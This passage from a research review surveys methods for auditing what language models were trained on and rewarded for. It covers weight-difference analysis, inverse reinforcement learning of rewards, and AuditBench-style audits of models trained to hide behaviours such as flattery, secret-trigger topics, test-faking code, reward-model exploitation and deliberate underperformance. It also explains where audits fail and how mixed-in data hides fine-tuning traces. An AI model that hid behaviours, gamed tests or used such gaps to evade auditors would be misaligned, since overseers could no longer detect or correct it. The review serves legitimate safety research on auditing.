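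The theorem applies to fully connected and convolutional networks that have no bias terms after the first layer and no skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it. Transformers have skip connections, so the theorem doesn't cover language models. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* extends the attack to networks trained on more than two classes, with weight decay, or with other losses, using images of up to 32 × 32 pixels. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that all such attacks work only on simple models trained on at most a few thousand examples.

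*ImpMIA* therefore uses the equation for an easier task. The attacker starts with a pool of candidate examples and selects those that best satisfy the conditions as the most likely to be in the training set. This would suit an auditor who suspects that a developer used particular files, but it can't find training data outside the pool.

### Recovering text

An attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but can't do the same with a word, because words are discrete. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore selected existing texts instead of generating new ones. They assumed that the attacker has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning and knows the optimizer and the number of training steps. Many companies release both sets of weights but not the data.

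Their method first has the fine-tuned model label a large collection of public texts, here taken from Wikipedia. It then calculates how training on each text would change the original model, and selects a set whose combined effect would move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones. To test each selected set of 1,000 texts, they trained the original model on it and compared the result with training on 1,000 random texts and with training on the real data.

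| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | Real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting news into 4 topics (AG News) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting texts into 14 categories (DBPedia) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on web documents. Training on the texts they selected gave a perplexity of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random texts and 2.0 for the real data. But the selected texts were barely closer in meaning to the real data than the random ones were, with a distance of 1.329 compared with 1.331, and they shared about as much vocabulary with it. Different texts can evidently push a model in similar directions, so finding a useful substitute for the training data doesn't show what the developers used.

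An auditor may only need to know what kinds of text a model learned from. *WARP* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's weights to estimate how much of its training data came from each domain. Its average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small, in both cases about a third lower than that of the best competing method. The method compares the model with a reference checkpoint, and its most accurate version also learns from models trained on known mixtures.

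Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, had models describe their own fine-tuning. They invented thousands of news headlines, generated 100 stories for each without including the headline, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each set. Using 8,760 copies, they then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to make any copy it was attached to answer the question "What news headline have you been trained on?" On 100 new copies, the adapter recovered the headlines better than questioning the model without it or summarising a story the model had written.

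In a second experiment, each copy had learned to mention a topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. The adapter's answers about the topic scored an average of 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.38 for a method that asked each copy 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did almost as well when the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character it had never encountered. But an adapter trained on topics was essentially useless for headlines, and vice versa, so the auditor has to know what kind of fact to look for. The auditor also needs thousands of labelled examples from the same original model.

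### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, recovered the subject of fine-tuning without any labelled examples. They studied 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, that other researchers might use to practise audits. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six were trained to play a game in which they hint at a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

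The method starts with 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The researchers ran each text through the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after it, and recorded the internal activity in the middle layer for the first five tokens (words or parts of words). At each position *j* they subtracted one from the other and averaged over all the texts:

δⱼ = average of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before)

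The average difference on unrelated text contained clear signs of the training subject, though it should have been close to zero if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles cakes. The researchers read the difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and looked at which words the model predicted. For the model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Depending on the type of model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. Second, they added a magnified version of the difference to the model's activity while it wrote. Asked for a short joke, the financial model produced "Triple the risk to make returns?"

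Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the model had been fine-tuned to do. The agent could also ask both versions of the model a limited number of questions. Other agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts, and the best of them could ask up to 50 questions. A second language model, which knew the correct answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a description had to identify the general topic to earn a 2 and include particular facts, such as the instruction to bake at 450 degrees, to earn a higher grade.

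| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that white-box access can reveal something about training that is hard to learn from behaviour. Minder and colleagues, however, use "finetuning objective" mostly to mean the subject of the training data, or what the model learned from it. The agent did not have to identify the loss. It described the cat-loving model as "Finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content" and received the top grade, because the grading was based on what the model had come to like. The same description would be wrong about the training data, which contained only numbers.

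The researchers suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by favouring that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the direction of the average difference with the earlier model's activity. Performance on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. On unrelated text it improved in two of them, as expected if the constant bias was doing harm. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much during fine-tuning that almost any such replacement disrupted it.

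Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the trace. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents about false facts. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With 80,000, the magnified difference had almost no effect on the model's writing, although some relevant words still appeared for one model. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less thoroughly, most noticeably in a small Llama model, whose trace had vanished with only 4,000 web texts.

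Developers seldom train a released model on just one subject. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning left a weaker trace when a model had adapted to a broader domain, and that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be poor stand-ins for realistic ones. A developer who wanted to hide the subject of some fine-tuning could also mix in other data.

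The method also requires an earlier version of the model, because the finished weights alone aren't enough to calculate the difference. That version doesn't have to be the one from immediately before the fine-tuning. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers used the version from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of both stages, and the agent did about as well.

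### Reading the finished weights alone

Without an earlier model, an auditor can still look for weights that training never changed. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments of Takehi and colleagues with Claude Opus 5.5 and added untrained networks as controls. In one test, Claude received the weights of small networks that had learned simple control tasks, such as swinging up a jointed arm. To disguise the tasks, Kundu gave every network ten inputs and left the unneeded ones at zero. The weights leading from an input that is always zero receive no gradient, so they keep their random starting values and reveal how many inputs the task really had.

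Claude mentioned unused inputs in 7 of 28 attempts and named the right task in all 7. It was wrong in the other 21, usually naming a well-known task whose network would have the same shape. It recognised all ten untrained networks in the study, often from the scale of their random weights.

Three other networks had learned to predict text in Python, romanised Japanese or English. Claude correctly found the part that copies repeated text in all 15 attempts, but every time it said the training text was English. Its own analysis had suggested that the Python network used a larger set of characters, but Claude explained this away. GPT-6 Astra always named the right language in the original experiments, so such weights probably contain the evidence, and Claude failed to use it.

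Working out what a network computes is a different task from inferring what text it learned from. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the weights of small transformers and work out what those transformers compute. It reached 99.0 per cent accuracy on transformers it had not seen. An early version levelled off at 45 per cent because it took a shortcut through the input and never processed the weight matrices.

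Claude did better when it had to choose between two known objectives. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of small Gemma models on the same questions in the same order. One model in each pair learned to give the correct answer, and the other learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude picked out the second model from the weights alone in all six attempts, while Astra had failed at this task. Claude found that one model's late layers copied answer labels such as "A" and "B" much more strongly. However, guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight, and Claude had the vocabulary, which Astra may not have had. Claude still recovered the training objective, but in a limited sense, because it had both models and only two possible objectives to choose from.

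Kundu's experiments on failing policies had no such list of candidates. In one, a car had to swing back and forth to get out of a valley. Kundu had rewarded it for any progress to the right, so it learned to push right constantly and never got out. In the other, a spacecraft hovered forever because Kundu had set no penalty for hovering and had penalized coming to rest as heavily as crashing. Claude received the weights, the standard code for each environment and a recording of one failure, and had to explain the problem and fix it.

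In all ten attempts, Claude correctly described what was wrong with the policy, such as that the spacecraft kept its vertical speed at zero and barely responded to its height. It never guessed the reward that had caused the problem. Kundu had not asked for the reward, and thinks nobody could have known it from the material Claude was given. For example, a policy that always pushes a car right could also have come from a reward for pushing right, whether or not the car moved.

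## Inferring the training reward of language models

Some researchers have tried to estimate the training reward by applying inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models. They mostly study models they trained themselves, so they can compare the reward they recover with the one they used.

### Text generation as a decision problem

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process with its reward missing. Each action only appends a token to the text, so an observer knows exactly how actions change the state, which is rarely true in robotics. Many methods simplify further by treating the prompt *x* as the only state and the whole response *y* as a single action.

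When the reward comes from people, annotators choose between two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to score the chosen response higher. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)))

A response that scores 2 points more than another should win 88 per cent of the time. Sun and van der Schaar count fitting these scores to human choices as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it infers a reward from the choices. An auditor seldom has those choices, but can make substitute pairs by giving the same prompts to the finished model and an earlier version, then labelling the finished model's responses as preferred. Nobody has judged these pairs, so the labels show only which model wrote each response.

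An auditor who has both sets of weights can also calculate a reward directly. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting away from its starting point π₀, with a penalty of strength β. The best possible policy under such a penalty is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

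Suppose training tripled the probability of one response and cut that of another to a quarter. The ratio of their probabilities changed by a factor of 12, so the first response's reward must have been higher than the second's by β log 12, or about 2.5β. This calculation doesn't require understanding the network before or after training. Z(x) stays unknown, because adding 5 points to the reward of every response to a prompt would have produced the same model.

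The formula requires that training reached the optimum, and it attributes every difference between the two models to the reward. In the invented example of the firm with 32 shopping assistants, the preference for the firm's products came from seed 17, but the formula would assign a higher reward to recommending them. It also yields a reward when the developers used none. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, ordinary fine-tuning on example responses is equivalent to a form of IRL, and extracts a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model's probabilities.

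In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the same quantity from samples alone. They train a network to pick out the finished model's response from among several by the earlier model. The network's scores correlated with the original reward at 0.89 or higher in every configuration. New models trained on these scores won between 48 and 52 per cent of comparisons with the original trained models. The researchers say their method only needs to find a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one used in training.

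### Recovering a score for toxicity

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a reward model that scored toxicity to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover this reward by training a single linear layer on the language model's fixed internal representations to score non-toxic text above toxic text. The recovered rewards matched human labels on 84.15 per cent of comments for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger one.

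These figures are slightly better than those of the reward model used to train the two models. That would be an advantage in a toxicity detector, but it shows that the reconstruction is inexact, since a perfect copy would have repeated the original's mistakes. In an analysis of errors, the reward recovered from the larger model agreed with the original reward model on 72.0 per cent of test comments. The original classified most of the comments as non-toxic, so a rule that classifies everything as non-toxic would agree with it 64.2 per cent of the time. One of the recovered rewards classified every comment as non-toxic. It came from a 70-million-weight model whose training had barely changed its toxicity, so the method had almost no evidence from which to infer the reward.

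The method also relied on substantial prior knowledge of what training had changed. Joselowitz and colleagues supplied pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, which an auditor could not have prepared without already suspecting that training had changed the model's toxicity.

Even with the hint, several rewards fitted. Joselowitz and colleagues ran IRL for 60 epochs and kept the reward from each. Eight of these separated toxic from non-toxic text similarly well, but some gave toxic text large penalties while others mainly gave non-toxic text large bonuses. They consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a new model, but it leaves an auditor with eight candidates for the reward the developers used.

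*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, tries to narrow the choice by concentrating on "failures", the pairs that the current estimate ranks wrongly or almost equally. Its method, Failure-Aware IRL, adds two scores, one learned from all pairs and the other only from failures. The second score has to separate the responses in a pair by a wider margin. The method starts with obvious errors and moves on to subtler ones. It can find failures from its own margins or, if it is given toxicity labels, from its mistakes on them.

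Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement shrinks the set of rewards that fit, but it may also exclude the true reward. Suppose that 20 per cent of the earlier model's responses are toxic and 4 per cent of the trained model's are. In about 3 per cent of random pairs, the trained model's response will be toxic and the earlier model's harmless. The true reward scores the harmless response higher, which contradicts the pair's label, so the method would treat the pair as a failure and push the estimate away from the true reward. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their margin test may wrongly flag an ambiguous preference as an error.

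Their results for the Pythia model with 410 million weights are consistent with this worry. F1 measures how well a reward works as a classifier, with 1 as a perfect score. The last column gives the distance between the recovered and original rewards after adjusting for scale and constant shifts. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for exact opposites.

| Method | F1 | Distance from the original reward |
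| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum-margin IRL | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy, failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy, failures found from margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was further from the original reward than either standard method. (Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels had the lowest distance, but their figures contradict this.) The classifier may have been further away because most pairs contain two harmless responses. To rank these pairs "correctly", a method has to pick up other habits that distinguish the trained model's writing, such as its typical length. Only the version with toxicity labels came closer to the original reward, and an auditor would have to know the subject of the reward to supply those labels.

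The recovered rewards were still useful. Patel and colleagues trained a 360-million-weight model on a failure-aware reward, and about 6 per cent of its output was toxic, compared with 9 per cent for a standard IRL reward and 4 per cent for the original. But when few pairs in the data contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one, the failure-aware method did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

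### Keeping track of uncertainty

Instead of choosing one reward, an auditor can report how much the evidence leaves open. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do this with a Bayesian version of IRL. They describe each response *o* by a list of features φ(o), taken from a language model's internal representation, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + …

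Every weight θᵢ starts with an average of zero and the same variance. The pairs then update these beliefs through the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is an average and a variance σᵢ² for each weight, which also give a variance for the reward of any text:

Var R(o) = σ₁²φ₁(o)² + σ₂²φ₂(o)² + …

Suppose there are two features, toxicity and length, and both weights start with a variance of 1. If the two responses in every pair are equally long, the data may reduce the variance of the toxicity weight to 0.01 but leave the variance of the length weight at 1. A text with a toxicity of 1 and average length (a value of 0) then has a reward variance of 0.01. An equally toxic but unusually long text, with a length value of 3, has a variance of 9.01, so the auditor would know not to trust its reward estimate.

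Bou and colleagues divided their pairs into five rounds and started each round from the previous round's result. They measured the remaining uncertainty by the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the range of plausible weights narrows. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs hardly changed, going from 76.0 to 75.2 per cent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy after five rounds was 77.3 per cent.

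The smaller Llama represents each token with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each, the fall from −196 to −897 means that the typical variance of a weight fell by only about 30 per cent. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same answer whether the pairs arrived in one batch or five, so the difference must come from additional data or from the approximation that Bou and colleagues used.

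Reward variance was a good indicator of unusual text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, responses to those prompts had a higher reward variance than other responses in 86 to 88 per cent of comparisons. An ordinary toxicity score distinguished them in only 55 to 58 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

The approximation stores a separate variance for each weight and ignores correlations between weights, so it understates uncertainty when two features always occur together. Suppose every insulting response in the data also contains swear words. The data then show that the reward penalises the combination, but not how much of the penalty belongs to each feature. The two weights should be jointly constrained but individually uncertain, yet the approximation gives both a small variance. In a simple Gaussian calculation where the data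 raise the precision of each weight (1 divided by its variance) from 1 to 100, the reward for a friendly message full of swearing should have a variance of 2, but the approximation gives 0.02. An auditor would get no warning that the reward is uncertain for messages that contain only one of the two features. The variances also cover only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features, which Bou and colleagues list as a limitation.

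### Putting a known reward into words

A list of 2,048 weights is hard for a person to use. Obj-Disco, a method that Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, introduce, produces a short list of objectives in plain language, each with a weight. It builds up the list one objective at a time:

1. It draws 100 random prompts and collects responses from several checkpoints. For each response, it compares the reward with the reward that the current list predicts. If the reward is 0.8 and the list predicts 0.5, the squared error is 0.09. It keeps the 25 prompts with the highest average error.
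2. It shows a language model how the responses to these prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, three prompts at a time, along with the objectives already on the list. The language model proposes two new objectives for each batch, in a few words each.
3. A language model acting as judge scores the responses on each proposed objective. A regression then fits weights to the rewards at the earlier checkpoints, and the method chooses the objective that leaves the smallest error at the last checkpoint. This is a *greedy* choice, because it takes the best next addition without searching for the best complete list.
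4. It checks whether the average of several judges, working from the description alone, comes close to the original scores. It also checks whether the average score follows a simple trend across the checkpoints, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off. The objective joins the list only if it passes both checks.

Chen and colleagues report that the lists consistently capture more than 90 per cent of reward behaviour. They trained a new model on the discovered objectives, then divided its average score on the original reward by the original trained model's average score. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the variation in the reward the objectives explain, and it doesn't subtract what the model earned before training. If a model scored 0.80 before training and 0.90 after, a new model that learned nothing would still get 89 per cent.

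In a separate check, human participants saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for the best competing method and 20.6 per cent for the untrained model. Chance would be 25 per cent. The objectives therefore captured some of the original behaviour, though the resemblance was far from complete.

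In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an open-source reward model meant to promote helpfulness. One list of objectives the method produced gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to longer responses and 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". The method found some kind of misaligned objective in 58.8 per cent of 34 trials. Asking a language model for a complete list in one go never found one. Choosing from a prepared list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1 per cent of trials, which is not significantly different from the method's rate.

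The researchers also tried to repair one such reward by replacing an objective that favoured detailed descriptions of illegal activity with one that discouraged harmful advice, then training the model again. They found no misaligned objective in ten further trials. If the problem had been as easy to find as before, the probability of ten misses in a row would have been about 1 in 7,000.

Obj-Disco requires being able to query the reward. Step 1 uses the reward for every response to calculate the errors, and step 3 fits the weights to the same scores. The method therefore explains in words a reward that someone already has, rather than recovering an unknown reward from a finished model. It also uses the intermediate checkpoints. Chen and colleagues tested it with reward scores but only the first and last checkpoints, and it found a misaligned objective in one of four trials, compared with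 three of four when it had the same scores and the full sequence. A developer with an opaque reward model can meet these requirements, but an outside auditor usually can't.

### What the methods need

| Method | What it is given | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward modelling, as Sun and van der Schaar describe it | Human choices between responses | A score for each response |
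| Joselowitz and colleagues | Toxic and non-toxic texts, standing for behaviour before and after training | A score for each text |
| Patel and colleagues | Responses from before and after training, optionally with toxicity labels | A score for each response |
| Bou and colleagues | Responses from before and after training | A score with a measure of uncertainty |
| Beigi and colleagues | Responses from before and after training, plus examples of known reward hacking | A score divided into features, with suspicious ones marked |
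| Chen and colleagues | Responses from several checkpoints and the reward for each | A weighted list of objectives in words |

None of these methods works from the finished model alone. The middle four don't use the original reward during inference; the researchers use it only to train the model and check the result. These four methods return a revealed objective, and treating it as the training objective assumes that the reward caused the whole change in behaviour.

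### Good predictions and new situations

A recovered reward can predict preferences well and still be wrong about unfamiliar text. Suppose the developers penalised insults and an auditor recovers a penalty for swear words. If 95 per cent of the texts contain both or neither, the two rewards agree on 95 per cent of the texts but disagree on every insult without swear words. Testing more texts of the original kind would only confirm the 95 per cent agreement.

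Training a new model on the recovered reward is a harder test, because optimization favors responses that the reward overrates. A model that Bou and colleagues trained on the reward from their first round produced such responses, avoiding toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from rounds two to five led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did, although accuracy on pairs gave little reason to prefer these later rounds.

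Passing this test doesn't show that the rewards match. The new model usually sees similar prompts, and the penalty for drifting keeps it close to familiar responses. The rewards R₁ and R₂ from the example with states A and B would both pass, because they lead to the same behaviour.

A more direct test would hold the recovered reward fixed and compare its scores with those of the original reward on a different kind of text. The most informative texts would be those on which equally accurate rewards, such as the eight that Joselowitz and colleagues found, disagree. The comparison should also include a trivial rule, since 72 per cent agreement is only eight points better than the 64 per cent achieved by calling everything non-toxic. Patel and colleagues did part of this by inferring rewards from model outputs and testing them on 10,000 comments written by people. The failure-aware reward was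 right on 1,001 comments that the standard one got wrong, and the standard one was right on 457 that the failure-aware one got wrong. But they compared both with toxicity labels, so the result shows which reward detects toxicity better, not which is closer to the original.

Researchers can run the direct test because they still have the reward they used. An auditor without it can only put the model in a new situation and watch what it does, which shows what the model learned. In CoinRun, moving the coin revealed that the agent had learned to run to the right. Someone who applied IRL to those runs would have become more confident that the engineers had rewarded reaching the wall, when they had in fact rewarded reaching the coin.

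## Audits of models with hidden behaviours

When an audit of a released model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model and test whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can discover it. Earlier work had produced only a handful of such models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 and used them to compare black-box and white-box tools.

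### How AuditBench works

The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

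Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour by two routes. On the conversation route, the model learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. On the document route, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. During the audit, every model's instructions identified it as PRISM-4. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two routes and two methods.

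The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and change that model's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to list ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

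This scoring rule is generous. It doesn't penalise nine wrong guesses, and every model had a hidden behaviour to find. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without looking at the model and succeed 71 per cent of the time, more often than the agent did with any tool. The agent didn't have the list, so its success rates are still useful for comparing tools, but they don't indicate how far to trust an auditor's report.

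### Which tools helped

Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Three black-box tools gave it other ways to get text out of the model. None helped when the agent used them directly, but they helped a great deal when another model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results.

| Black-box tool | Used directly | With a helper model writing the inputs |
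| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | about 35% | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, outside any conversation | about 35% | 58.0% |

The five white-box tools had mixed results. Two were a sparse autoencoder and the *logit lens*, which converts activity at an intermediate layer into the words the model would predict from it. A third was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The other two *steered* the model by adding a direction to its activity, one towards honesty and the other towards answers that begin with a confession.

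On document-trained models with the weaker training against admissions, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, the rate stayed close to 34 per cent. With the stronger training, it fell by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. These changes nearly cancel out. Steering towards honesty lowered the rate most, to 22.3 per cent overall, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they weren't guilty of and the agent followed up these false leads. The other four white-box tools averaged between 38 and 39 per cent, slightly better than ordinary chat.

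These scores partly reflect how the tools were set up. They can't mean that weights contain less evidence than behaviour, because anyone with the weights can also run the model. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle each supplied one fixed set of readings, taken at a single layer while the model processed 50 general questions. The best black-box tools could produce 100 new inputs each time the agent called them, and the agent could suggest what to try. A white-box tool that the agent could also use to follow up a suspicion might do considerably better.

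Even the fixed readings were sometimes very useful. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. Two of the black-box tools that used a helper model did about as well as the oracle, with 15 successful runs each.

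### Evidence the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' output without the agent, and found that a tool could reveal good evidence without improving the agent's success rate. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. In other cases, a tool distracted the agent. One configuration supplied summaries of 50 conversations that a separate auditing program had held with the model. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. They were better at spotting a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but worse at spotting one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60).

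The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder detected features for the input and output formats used in programming contests, which is a good clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The link between this clue and the behaviour is much easier to see once one knows the answer.

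A low success rate can result from a weak auditing agent as well as from weak evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may depend less on a helper model, but they used only one agent model in the main experiment.

### The same behaviour by another route

The best tool succeeded on about 85 per cent of runs with document-trained models. Its overall average was 58.0 per cent, which implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on conversation-trained models, although the 14 behaviours were the same. This is probably because the tool has the model continue plain text, and the document-trained models had learned their behaviours from plain text that described them. The two training methods may also have produced behaviours of different strengths, which could explain some of the difference.

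Some successful tools thus worked by recovering traces of the training data. When made to write the user's messages, the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained one. The second result is more surprising because the researchers had instilled the behaviour by training that model only on the assistant's side of the conversations.

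The training route also affects how much an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and that the auditing agent never reports the behaviour when it is absent. If an agent using the best tool fails to name the behaviour, the probability falls to 13 per cent for a behaviour instilled through documents, but only to 41 per cent for one instilled through conversations. An auditor who doesn't know how the model was trained can't tell which figure applies.

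### Naming a behaviour and finding the reason for it

An AuditBench run succeeded if the agent named the behaviour. The agent did not have to identify the training objective, which was the same for every behaviour. The researchers instilled each one by training a model to predict text, and only the text differed. The agent also did not have to identify the developers' intent. The researchers trained a model to favour Russia because they needed a test case, so an auditor could have identified the behaviour correctly and still wrongly concluded that the model's makers worked for Russia.

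In an earlier test, auditors had to find a model's underlying objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, taught a model about errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that they had never rewarded it for exploiting. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective, but their success depended on access to the training data.

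Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with an auditing agent and a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model had been trained on text about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, and had learned to act on 47 of them. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward models' errors.

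When agents had no access to the training data, the most useful tool was a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes internal activity in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents without it succeeded less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. When agents could search the pretraining data alone, they often found the documents about the fictional study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no advantage.

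The researchers trained the natural language autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Even a successful agent would have learned only how the model represented its own behaviour, not which loss had produced it.

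Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, also found that habits were easier to uncover than their common cause. They extended Goel and colleagues' method, which adds a small set of weights to make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. On a Llama version of the model with the reward-model objective, their adapter uncovered 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 when they questioned the model without it, but did not reveal that the model was trying to score well with reward models.

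The same adapter raised the agent's success rate on AuditBench to 59 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool and 44 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. The 59 per cent probably isn't comparable with the 58.0 per cent above. Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in some of their training data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment, but Shenoy and colleagues appear to have used the older models.

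The adapter also produces many false reports. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of responses from two models that were deliberately underperforming, and in 15.8 per cent of responses from AuditBench models that weren't. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

### How far to trust descriptions in words

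Because descriptions of internal activity are easy to read, readers can miss their errors. An activation oracle may also guess its answer from the question, for example when asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes the developers of one oracle, who warn that it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways to reduce invented and vague answers, but report only marginal gains in capability.

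Natural language autoencoders don't need a question, but their training rewards descriptions from which the activity can be reconstructed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that such a description can still be wrong about what the activity does. Similarly, a neighbour may be able to find the right house from the description "the house with the haunted attic" even though the attic has no ghost.

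Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on particular claims by replacing each of 1,517 specific claims from one released tool's descriptions with a false alternative. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. The other 98 per cent weren't necessarily false. Even when a topic was known to be present in the activity, the test detected it only 28 per cent of the time. Still, a good reconstruction is evidently weak evidence for any particular detail in the description.

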